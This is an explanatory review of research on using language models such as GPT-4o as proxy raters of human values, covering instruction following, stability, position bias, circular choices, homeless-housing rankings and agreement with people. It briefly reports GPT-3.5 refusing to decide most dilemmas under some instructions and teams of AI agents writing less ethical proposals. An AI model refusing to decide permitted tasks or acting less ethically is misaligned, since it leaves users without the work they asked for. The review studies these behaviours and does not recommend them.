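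A direct check would take much less work. An evaluator could run the rule as code on every pair that GPT-4o judged and count the mismatches. Pairs with a Priority gap just above or below 0.5 would be the most informative, because a model that applies "close" only loosely should make most of its mistakes there. Parashar and colleagues do not report such a count.

### When the instructions run out

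An evaluator can directly check whether the model applied the values it was given only if those values form an exact rule, which ordinary code could apply anyway. When the values are looser, the model supplies whatever they leave unspecified, and the evaluator has no correct ratings to compare with the model's.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, give a reason to accept some looseness in how a model applies the values it was given. They consider whether judges could use language models as advisers. They argue that a typical legal case can't be reduced to if-then rules, because neither the facts nor the law is precise enough. Judges therefore have to fill gaps, but they must follow principles that a legislature or earlier courts have chosen. A model that could do the same would be useful even though no formula could replace it.

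Parashar and colleagues tried looser instructions in two of their tests. In the firefighting test, they had ChatGPT write vaguer prompts, including one to pick the scenario that "seems more difficult". The average preference score across the prompt variations was 5.26, versus 5.23 for the original. This is only partly reassuring because the prompt with vaguer criteria still names the two measures whose sum is the preference score.

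In the other test, Parashar and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a fair compromise between four groups with an interest in the grid. The policymaker and the community advocate cared about Fairness and Priority, the market operator about Cost, and the utility operator about Resilience and Cost. When the researchers removed Cost from the utility operator's list, the search moved towards plans with higher Cost and higher Priority. That is the right direction, because only the market operator still cared about Cost. But "fair compromise" has no precise meaning here, so it is impossible to say how far the plans should have moved.

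Different models tend to fill gaps in the values they are given in similar ways. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested models from four families on 1,079 dilemmas with up to six actions, each based on a different moral concern, such as care, fairness, loyalty or authority. When all the actions were available, the models chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. The dilemmas may partly explain this, since nearly all include an action based on care and only about three-quarters include one based on loyalty. Still, an evaluator who replaces one company's model with another's may get the same unstated values and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

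Instructions can also conflict. The firefighting prompt defines the preferred scenario as the more difficult one, with more damage. The criteria that follow include damage from the chemical retardant and the risk of fire spreading, but not damage from untreated fires, although GPT-4o receives that figure too. Suppose untreated fire destroys most of the buildings in one scenario, while a second has slightly more chemical damage and a slightly higher risk of spread. The first scenario better fits the definition of difficulty, but the second ranks higher on the criteria. The prompt also tells the model to stick to the criteria and not create its own rules, so the criteria probably take precedence, but the user may not have intended that result.

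Under either standard, "preferred" in this test means that GPT-4o chose a scenario as a difficult case for the drone, not that it found the scenario ethically better or approved of the damage. Reading the firefighting results as a ranking from most to least ethical would roughly reverse the order. MIT News describes the aim as finding informative scenarios for human stakeholders to evaluate more closely.

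### Models told to follow a moral principle

Engel and colleagues tested instructions that are looser than a formula but still rule out some answers. They gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, including many versions of the *trolley problem*, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing fewer. In some runs the prompt contained no principle. In others it contained one of the following:

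- **Utilitarian:** save as many lives as possible.
- **Deontological:** human dignity is absolute, and nobody may weigh lives against each other.
- **Balancing:** dignity has intrinsic value, but the model may weigh it against other considerations, including the number of lives saved.

The study collected 65,575 answers. For GPT-3.5, the most striking result was how often it refused to decide. For GPT-4 and o3-mini (a small model that reasons before answering), the table gives the share of answers that sacrificed the smaller number.

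| Principle in the prompt | GPT-3.5 refused to decide | GPT-4 chose the sacrifice | o3-mini chose the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| Utilitarian | 5% | 87% | 82% |
| Deontological | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 80% | 89% | 73% |

The deontological instruction had a large effect on o3-mini and a small one on GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 mostly declined to answer. Engel and colleagues count a refusal as a decision not to sacrifice anyone. With all three models combined, the instruction cut the rate of sacrifice from 64% to 29%, but in many of the answers counted as decisions not to sacrifice, GPT-3.5 was refusing to choose rather than applying the principle. A refusal might help a judge by marking a case as hard, but SEED-SET's program cannot use one because it needs a "1" or a "2".

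Whether GPT-4 followed its instructions also depended on the dilemma. In the footbridge version, where saving five people means pushing a man in front of the trolley, GPT-4 always followed the deontological instruction and did not push him. When it could save the five by pulling a lever that diverted the trolley towards one person, it pulled the lever whatever the prompt said. It also consistently chose to kill a healthy hospital patient and give her organs to five others, even when instructed that dignity is absolute. Testing GPT-4 only on the footbridge would therefore have suggested that it reliably followed instructions. GPT-3.5 made the opposite error on the footbridge, never pushing the man even when the prompt told it to save the most lives.

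Engel and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is unwilling to balance the two principles, but their evidence for this is weaker. The balancing instruction barely changed its overall rate of sacrifice, at 73% instead of 76%, but a model that was already weighing both concerns would not change much either. Under the balancing instruction, o3-mini diverted the trolley in 96% of its answers and left the healthy patient alone in 76%. Someone who cared about both dignity and the number of lives might answer similarly. Since the instruction doesn't specify where the balance lies, it is hard to know what would count as disobeying it. GPT-4 is easier to fault because it chose the sacrifice slightly more often under the balancing instruction than under the utilitarian one.

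The study's 2026 journal version, whose abstract Roth (2026) reproduces in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, adds four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human respondents, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most sensitive to instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias, and the instructions had little effect on them. Choosing the rater that agrees most with people could therefore mean passing over one that responds better to stated values. A model that responds more to an instruction does not necessarily follow it better, though, because it can overreact.

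### Reversing a model's own preference

An older experiment only told models which of two values was more important. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas that set truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, short-term against long-term interests, or justice against mercy. They recorded each model's own choice, then told the model that the opposing value mattered more and counted how often it switched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in 83% of cases, and GPT-4o, the model that SEED-SET uses, in 71%.

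A model that chose at random would switch half the time, so 71% is only 21 points above chance. Mistral 7B switched most often, at 85%, but it is a small model that gave invalid responses to about a fifth of the study's prompts. A high switching rate may therefore reflect unstable original choices as much as a good understanding of the instruction.

Some failures to switch may be due to mislabeled options. Language models wrote the dilemmas and labeled each action with the value it was meant to represent, so some labels may be wrong. In one dilemma, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. Confronting him and urging him to confess is labeled as truth, and keeping his secret is labeled as loyalty. But talking to him privately before anyone else finds out could also be loyal.

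A strong preference was not necessarily hard to reverse, so a model's usual preferences are a poor guide to which instructions it will resist. On average, the models that Yuan and colleagues compared favoured truth over loyalty in 93% of the dilemmas where they gave a consistent answer, yet they followed instructions on that pair almost perfectly. Their preference for the community over the individual was weaker, at 72%, but they followed instructions on that pair only about 60% of the time.

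Stating the preferred value worked much better than demonstrating it with examples. Even with up to ten examples of choices that all favoured the opposing value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in only 44% of cases and GPT-4o in 40%. This matters for SEED-SET's travel test, in which GPT-4o received data on 12 real travellers and had to pick which of two new profiles was more likely to prefer flying. The profiles it chose resembled real air travellers in travel time and party size, but their waiting time averaged 87, compared with 47 in the records. Parashar and colleagues attribute the gap to their simulator, which generates long waits too often. They may be right, but the test cannot rule out that GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from its examples.

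### Newer models follow more readily

More recent work suggests that values stated in a prompt strongly affect what models write. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), short replies scored 0.83 for how well they expressed a value when the prompt named it, up from 0.57. The score rose less for conformity than for values such as achievement and security.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on conflicts between ten basic values. One conflict concerns a government plan to monitor all data to prevent terrorism. Each model responded neutrally, then as a stakeholder who favours a value (here, a security official), and then as one who opposes it (a civil-rights activist). GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed the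 value. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the supporter's response scored highest and the opponent's lowest, as expected. In a further test on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, an explicit instruction put the named value first in all 20 combinations.

These results are much better than GPT-4's on the trolley problems, but the task was easier, because a model can write a persuasive speech for a security official without deciding how much privacy the extra safety is worth. The models' flexibility also had limits. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues framed values negatively, some were harder to redirect than others. Under pressure to make a quick, high-stakes choice, the models shifted their priorities towards security and achieving goals.

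The ordering test also counts a shift of any size in the right direction. The grid user's values require more than that, because they specify when Priority should stop deciding the choice. A rater that responded to the prompt by always choosing the plan with the higher Priority would have shifted in the right direction, but it would be wrong whenever the plans are within 0.5 on Priority and the lower-Priority plan is cheaper.

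## Are its choices stable?

In SEED-SET, GPT-4o judges each pair of outcomes only once, so there is no check on whether it would give the same answer again. Repeating the question, swapping the two options, rewording the prompt, or using a different model can change the answer even when the outcomes are the same. So can raising the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so in theory identical questions get identical answers.

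### A steady average

Parashar and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the prompt and the language model in their firefighting test, then compared the preference scores of the scenarios the search found.

| What varied | Settings | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4o, original prompt, temperature 0 | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
| Temperature | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 | 5.40 ± 0.58 |
| Prompt | The original and two vaguer versions | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
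| Model | GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini | 5.37 ± 0.56 |

Each figure is an average, with standard deviation, over the last ten rounds of the search and five random starting points. The differences are small, and Parashar and colleagues conclude that the method is robust.

This is good evidence about the search but much weaker evidence about GPT-4o. Two raters can disagree about many pairs yet lead the search to scenarios with similar preference scores. Suppose two scenarios score 5.2 and 5.3. A rater that prefers the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday is inconsistent, but the average score barely changes. The program is also designed to tolerate some mistakes and smooth them out.

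An engineer who only wants difficult test cases may not care about such flips. But anyone who wants to know which of two particular plans a user would prefer needs to know how often individual answers changed, which Parashar and colleagues don't report. They could also have deliberately reversed one in ten of GPT-4o's answers, then one in five, to see how much inconsistency the search can tolerate before the scores drop.

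The paper attributes the steady scores partly to its use of pairwise questions, which it says "eliminates uncertainty from self-inconsistency". The accompanying explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, makes the broader claim that language models are not self-inconsistent at all. The two studies the paper cites, on writing assessment and CT scan quality, may well show that people are more consistent when they compare than when they score. But this is probably partly because a person's idea of a "7" drifts over a long session. That kind of drift can't happen when a model gets every question in a fresh prompt, so whether comparisons make a model consistent has to be tested on models.

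### Repeats, order and wording

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. The median rates for the two models were 4% and 6%, but each model had eight pairs with rates above 20%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which made this a hard test. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes in verdict may come from order rather than chance.

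Lowering the temperature to 0 made the models more consistent but not perfectly consistent, perhaps because of small differences in how the provider's servers run the calculation. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

An evaluator can also repeat the question and take the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, 11 repeats were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 trials with 95% probability, and the least stable comparisons needed 15. The majority of 11 runs will favor a plan about 99% of the time if the model picks that plan in 80% of runs, but only 75% of the time if the model picks it in 60% of runs.

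Repeating the question in the same order does not correct for a model's preference for one position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, they contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Choosing at random would produce this contradiction in 50% of pairs.

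A model's preference for the first or second option can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of Yagubyan's 29 comparisons. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it showed an order effect on 329 pairs and chose the second option in both orders on 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second option in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one, yet Norman and colleagues found it 4 percentage points from an even split on chatbot answers. In their study, GPT-4o was off by 4.5 points and the newer GPT-5.4 by 8.3, so a newer model isn't necessarily less biased. All of these tests used text, and GPT-4o may treat two lists of grid metrics differently. Parashar and colleagues don't report a test with the order swapped.

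Changing the point of view of a moral dilemma affects a model's verdict more than superficial rewording does. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered dilemmas while keeping the underlying conflict the same. Superficial changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that flipped without any rewording. Telling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. The flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. A grid manager and a rural customer could therefore describe the same priorities in their own words and get different rankings, particularly where the plans are hard to choose between.

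Yagubyan found a similar rate. Switching to an equivalent prompt with a different framing and structure changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Changing the model had about the same effect. The two models disagreed on 24% of the 29 comparisons, although both came from the same company.

### Comparing or scoring

Several studies have tested whether models are more consistent when comparing two items or scoring one at a time. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used answers with distracting features, which appeal to a model but don't make an answer better. About 35% of the pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of the absolute scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), scoring items separately produced almost no circular choices, as expected, because fixed scores can always be put in order.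 Pairwise comparison produced more. Asking the model to reason before a pairwise choice made its choices more accurate but also more often circular.

Scoring answers separately also has problems. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines a position bias caused by the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. Scores can also be too coarse to separate similar items. When Yagubyan's models scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the same models picked winners when they had to choose. A "1" from GPT-4o may likewise reflect a strong preference or almost none.

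Pairwise questions may still be better for SEED-SET, because they can reveal differences that scores don't. But they don't eliminate self-inconsistency in language models, and in some conditions they increase it.

### Circular choices

A rater that perfectly follows the grid user's threshold rule can still make circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Models also do this without such a rule. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models compared long answers to questions, the rate of circular choices was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's choices generally became more circular as the systems it compared got closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse throughout.

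Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for circular preferences in choices about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers varied the order, wording and labels, and the circular preferences persisted even within a single wording and order.

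Chawla and colleagues also tested whether one ranking plus random error could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. SEED-SET's probit formula assumes one ranking plus random error, so a larger noise setting would not make it fit. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may instead switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the numerical judgments models make on a person's behalf, such as how much that person would pay for an item.

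Other evidence suggests that models choose consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven recent models chose between outcomes in four areas, including countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. These findings are compatible with the contradictions found elsewhere if most pairs are easy and the contradictions lie mainly among close ones. That would still be a problem for SEED-SET, which deliberately looks for comparisons where the user's preference is uncertain.

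Averaging can hide this kind of instability. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated a different moral principle. Each model faced six sets of wrongs in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. A single ranking matched the model's usual choices in 36 of the 60, but the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst of seven violations to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

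When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had clear, nearly identical rankings with physical harm at the top. But the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets. SEED-SET's steady preference scores could hide unstable answers in the same way. Wasson and colleagues read the models' choices before any reasoning, as SEED-SET does in the grid test, and note that reasoning first can lead to different conclusions.

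### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested the stability of language models' choices about who gets scarce housing. The researchers used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered 35 to 54 questions on subjects such as health, debts and where they slept. To keep the records private, the researchers ran two small models, Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on their own computers.

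For each pair of households, the model chose which would get transitional housing, a scarce longer-term programme, and which would get emergency shelter. The prompt mentioned need and available resources but gave no rule for weighing them. The 325 adults alone form 52,650 pairs, so each run used a random 40%.

Pokharel and colleagues turned these choices into a ranking with *Rank Centrality*. In this method, an imaginary marker hops from household to household, and each household's score is the share of time the marker spends there. The marker is more likely to hop to another household the more often the model chose that household over the current one.

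Suppose a model compares households A, B and C, four times per pair. It chooses A over B, A over C and B over C three times each. When the marker is on B, the weights are ¾ for A and ¼ for C. On A, they are ¼ for each of the other two, and on C they are ¾ for each. Scaling each set to add up to 100% gives:

| Marker is on | Hops to A | Hops to B | Hops to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 50% |
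| B | 75% | – | 25% |
| C | 50% | 50% | – |

In the long run the marker spends about 39% of its time on A, 33% on B and 28% on C, so the ranking is A, B, C. Beating a household that often wins counts for more, because the marker is on that household more often. If the model always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the marker would move in a circle and all three would tie. With hundreds of households, the ranking hides contradictions like this because it still looks ordinary.

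Pokharel and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice with each model. The table gives the correlation between the two runs, then the correlation of each run with the VI-SPDAT, an official vulnerability score. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

| Group | Llama, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
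|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the agency used. Which answers influenced the ranking changed between runs too, and sometimes missing answers affected it. Pokharel and colleagues also found the two models inconsistent with each other. Llama's rankings had a weak negative correlation with the official score, and DeepSeek's had a weak positive one.

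The weak match with the VI-SPDAT is harder to interpret, because either the model or the score could be wrong. Researchers have criticised the score for racial bias and for predicting outcomes poorly, and many in the field no longer favour it. The prompt also didn't include the principle behind the score, which is to put the most vulnerable first. The disagreement between runs is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the official score being right.

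The rankings can also be compared with caseworkers' actual decisions. In a random pair of adults, one who received intensive housing help and one who did not, the VI-SPDAT ranks the recipient higher 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51% to 52% for DeepSeek, where 50% is chance. The margins of error for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap, and the official VI-SPDAT score has an advantage because caseworkers are supposed to consult it. For families and young people, no ranking did better than 57%. Caseworkers can place people only in available housing, so even a good measure of need would predict their decisions imperfectly.

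Pokharel and colleagues had a more favourable result in the same paper when they gave eight other models ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with 458 online participants. Like the participants, the models followed no clear principle when they had only basic household data, favouring the household at higher risk of further homelessness in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. When they had only a risk prediction, each model became highly consistent, as the participants had, and seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household. The models' answers to any one pair hardly changed over ten runs.

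This is compatible with the unstable rankings. The eight models were different, several of them much larger, and they read a short table instead of a long questionnaire. Resembling lay people on ten pairs also doesn't show that a model can rank hundreds of households reliably.

### The same households, a different prompt

Llama-3-8B was considerably more consistent in a follow-up study, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), which retested it on the same households with a new prompt. The prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years despite receiving help now. It also allowed ties and asked for a short reason, and the researchers set the temperature to 0.1. The correlation between Llama's two runs was now 0.90 for single adults, 0.88 for families and 0.92 for young people. These figures use Kendall's τ, which usually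 gives lower values than the earlier measure, so the change of measure does not explain the improvement.

Each run again used 40% of the pairs, so the sampling is unlikely to have caused the earlier instability. So much else changed at once that it is hard to say what made the difference. Pokharel and colleagues report that asking for a reason helped. The models sometimes named one household and then gave reasons for choosing the other, and a second model had to identify the final decision. An evaluator cannot call Llama-3-8B stable or unstable without specifying the prompt and settings.

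The follow-up also counted circular choices. Llama had the fewest of the three models tested and Qwen2.5-7B generally had the most, yet Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable from run to run. A model can make the same circular choices every time, so an evaluator needs to check for both circular choices and repeatability.

### Cheap checks

An evaluator can run most of these checks on the rater's own task in an afternoon. The first is to ask about each pair in both orders. If the rater picks the option in the same position both times, its answer reflects the order, and the evaluator should record no preference. If the prompt allows ties, the rater may call a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other. This is a milder disagreement than a full reversal, so it makes sense to count the two separately.

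Next, the evaluator can repeat a sample of questions unchanged, then have someone else write out the same values and ask again. The unchanged repeats provide a baseline. If 8% of answers flip on a plain repeat and 9% flip after rewording, the wording has made little difference. The sample should include many close pairs, since most flips are likely to occur there.

Counting circles requires no correct answers, only a complete set of comparisons among a few outcomes. Pokharel and colleagues used 30 items, or 435 pairs, and found that the share of circular triples in such a small sample is a good guide to the share in the full set. The count comes from the number of wins, w, for each of the n outcomes:

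Circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all outcomes

The first term is the number of possible triples. The second is the number of triples in which one outcome beats both others, and these triples cannot be circular. With three plans that each win once, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 circle. If one plan wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins, it gives 1 − 1 = 0.

Thirty outcomes form 4,060 triples, and a rater that answered at random would make about 1,015 of them circular. If the share of circular triples is high, collecting more comparisons won't fix it. If the user has a threshold rule like the one in the grid test, the evaluator should first run that rule as code on the same 30 outcomes, because the rater should reproduce any circular triples the rule creates.

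## How closely do its ratings agree with people's?

A model can pass every check for self-contradiction and still judge differently from the people it stands in for, so an evaluator also needs those people's own answers. Because people also disagree with one another, an agreement figure means little without a *human baseline*, the level of agreement among human raters. A model that agrees with each of two people on 73% of comparisons does about as well as another person would if the two agree with each other on 75%, but does poorly if they agree on 98%.

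Several recent studies found agreement close to the human baseline, though mostly on one kind of task.

### Recognising a value

In their study of value conflicts, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to score other models' responses and compared its scores with people's. Three data science undergraduates independently scored 150 randomly chosen responses, 25 from each of six models. One score, from 1 to 6, measured how much the writer resembled someone guided by a particular value, such as security. The other, from −2 to +2, measured whether the response criticised or defended that value. The table gives the average correlations.

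| Raters compared | Resemblance | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a student | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Two students | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus | 0.804 | 0.774 |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed with a student's almost as closely as the students' ratings agreed with one another. They agreed even more closely with those of the other model, Qwen3.6-plus, so agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than it seems. The human baseline is also limited because it comes from only three students of the same subject. A more varied group might have agreed less, both with one another and with GPT-4o.

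Results were similar for spotting faults in an AI system's conduct. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each judged whether 30 AI responses showed a particular fault from a written list. A model judge agreed with them in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and they agreed with one another in 88.9% of 90 comparisons.

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) labeled each option in thousands of dilemmas with the value that at least two of three models chose. Twelve graduate students then reviewed the labels for 120 of the dilemmas, with three students on each. On average, they accepted 80.3% of the labels from one list of moral values and 83.5% of those from another. Wu and colleagues give no human baseline, and the format probably raised the figures, because the students saw the models' label and only had to answer yes or no. A student who would have chosen "fairness" without seeing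 a label might still accept "care" when shown it.

The household-agent study found a strong correlation between people and the model, but it is hard to judge because Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report how much their participants agreed with one another. In 20 comparisons, repeated five times, participants picked the record that better served each value, and then the better record overall. Each pair came from different agents in the same scenario. If one agent tidied the kitchen and the other walked in circles, for example, anybody would have picked the same record, so the strong correlation could partly reflect easy comparisons.

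### Deciding which value should win

In one of Wu and colleagues' dilemmas, a village doctor's patient has a highly contagious disease and refuses to quarantine. The models labelled forcibly isolating the patient as care and respecting the refusal as liberty. Everyone on a panel could accept both labels, yet the panel could still split evenly over what the doctor should do.

Recognising which value an action expresses is a matter of reading, and most of the agreement figures above are about reading. So is the 91.8% agreement on checklist items in *Agent-ValueBench*. SEED-SET's proxy rater hardly needs this skill, because the metrics already show which plan serves rural areas better and which is cheaper. It has to decide which of those should win. An evaluator who cites an 80% or 90% agreement on value labels in support of a rater's choices is citing evidence about a different task. (The "better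 overall" question in the household study comes closer, but there the persona had already fixed how much each value should count.)

There is less evidence on how models weigh values against each other, and some of it is favourable. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave language models questions from an earlier survey of 607 people, chosen to represent the US population, and 140 AI practitioners. Each question set two aims for an AI system against each other, such as privacy against accuracy or safety against human autonomy, in medicine, banking, marketing or streaming. Eight models answered 50 times each. Their rankings of these trade-offs correlated with the public's at 0.81 to 0.88 and with the practitioners' at 0.82 to 0.88. The two human groups also agreed closely with each other.

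These figures are high for a task that involves weighing values against each other, but they come from the most consistent models. Yamani and colleagues began with 23 models and reported detailed results for the eight that gave the steadiest answers. Some of the smaller models chose almost at random. The correlations also compare group percentages, so a model can get a high correlation by favouring privacy most strongly in the same settings as the public does, without predicting what any one respondent would say.

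The models agreed with the public much less on another question from the same survey, which asked for the five most important of twelve values. The eight models chose the same five as the practitioners, and none included performance, which the public ranked second. The models' answers had correlations of 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's and 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners'. A proxy rater for a power company's customers might similarly have the priorities of the people who build AI systems.

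The models' priorities also shifted when the choices became concrete. They generally put fairness and privacy above performance in the abstract, but when they ranked specific requirements for four software products, performance came first or second for three of them. No people ranked those requirements, so we don't know whether people would have been more consistent. Still, rating a grid plan is much more like ranking specific requirements than ranking abstract values.

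*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. A model graded the ethics of proposals written by single AI agents and by teams of agents. Crowdworkers, who did not know which were which, gave each proposal in a sample an overall rating from 1 (a serious violation) to 4 (actively ethical). The rank correlation between the model's grades and the crowdworkers' ratings was 0.57, or 0.65 after leaving out 14 cases in which a single agent had refused the task. That is lower than the correlations for recognising values, although the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The crowdworkers' ratings still confirmed the main finding from the model's grades, that teams' proposals were less ethical than single agents'. The model could therefore identify which kind of system behaved worse, but it was much less reliable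 on individual proposals.

### Thirty scenarios, slightly reworded

Probably the best-known result in favour of model raters comes from Dillion and colleagues (2023), who compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 moral scenarios from published psychology studies and found a correlation of 0.95. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agreement holds when the wording changes slightly.

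The researchers took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In the United States, 374 people rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times, after seeing some example scenarios with ratings. The table shows the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini for four of the pairs.

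| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigns to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Sets traps to kill *stray cats* | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Sets traps to kill *rats* | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to *shame* him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to *shave* him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
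| Pays off debts before buying things for *themselves* | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Pays off debts before buying food for *their children* | −0.32 | 3.81 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the traps differently for cats and rats, but neither rating was favorable. Its ratings barely changed in the other three pairs. Across all 30 scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

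| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The four models performed almost identically on the original scenarios, so those results could not be used to predict which would do best on new ones. On the new scenarios, Llama did better than the two OpenAI models, but its ratings still changed only about half as much as people's. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further to imitate people, using about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, but that training made almost no difference here.

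Some of the new versions are absurd. In one, somebody closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and it's unclear what a rating of that measures. The instructions did tell both people and models that strange wording was deliberate. People's ratings of the new versions were also closer to the middle of the scale, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. This probably accounts for part of the drop, but it can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gave equally favorable ratings to freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty.

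### Why agreement may not carry over

Schröder and colleagues argue that a model trained on text can be expected to respond well to wording that resembles its training data, but not necessarily to similar meanings. The original scenarios came from published studies, so the models may have been trained on them or on very similar text. A model that responds mainly to wording will treat two sentences as nearly the same if one says "rightfully convicted" and the other says "wrongfully convicted", because the phrases differ by only a few letters.

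Two raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose one person objects to trapping stray cats because cats are pets, while another objects to killing any animal. They would agree about cats but disagree about rats, and asking only about cats would not reveal the difference. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore records both the verdicts that people and models give and the moral principles they cite. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so matching reasons are only modest evidence that it will agree with people on new questions.

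The same doubt applies to much of the literature on models' ethical judgment. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Pairs of grid plans are new, since a simulator has only just produced the numbers. They are also simpler than a story about prisoners, so a rater may handle them well. But single words matter in a grid prompt too, and a rater that read "lower is better" as "higher is better" for Cost would get every decision that depended on Cost backwards.

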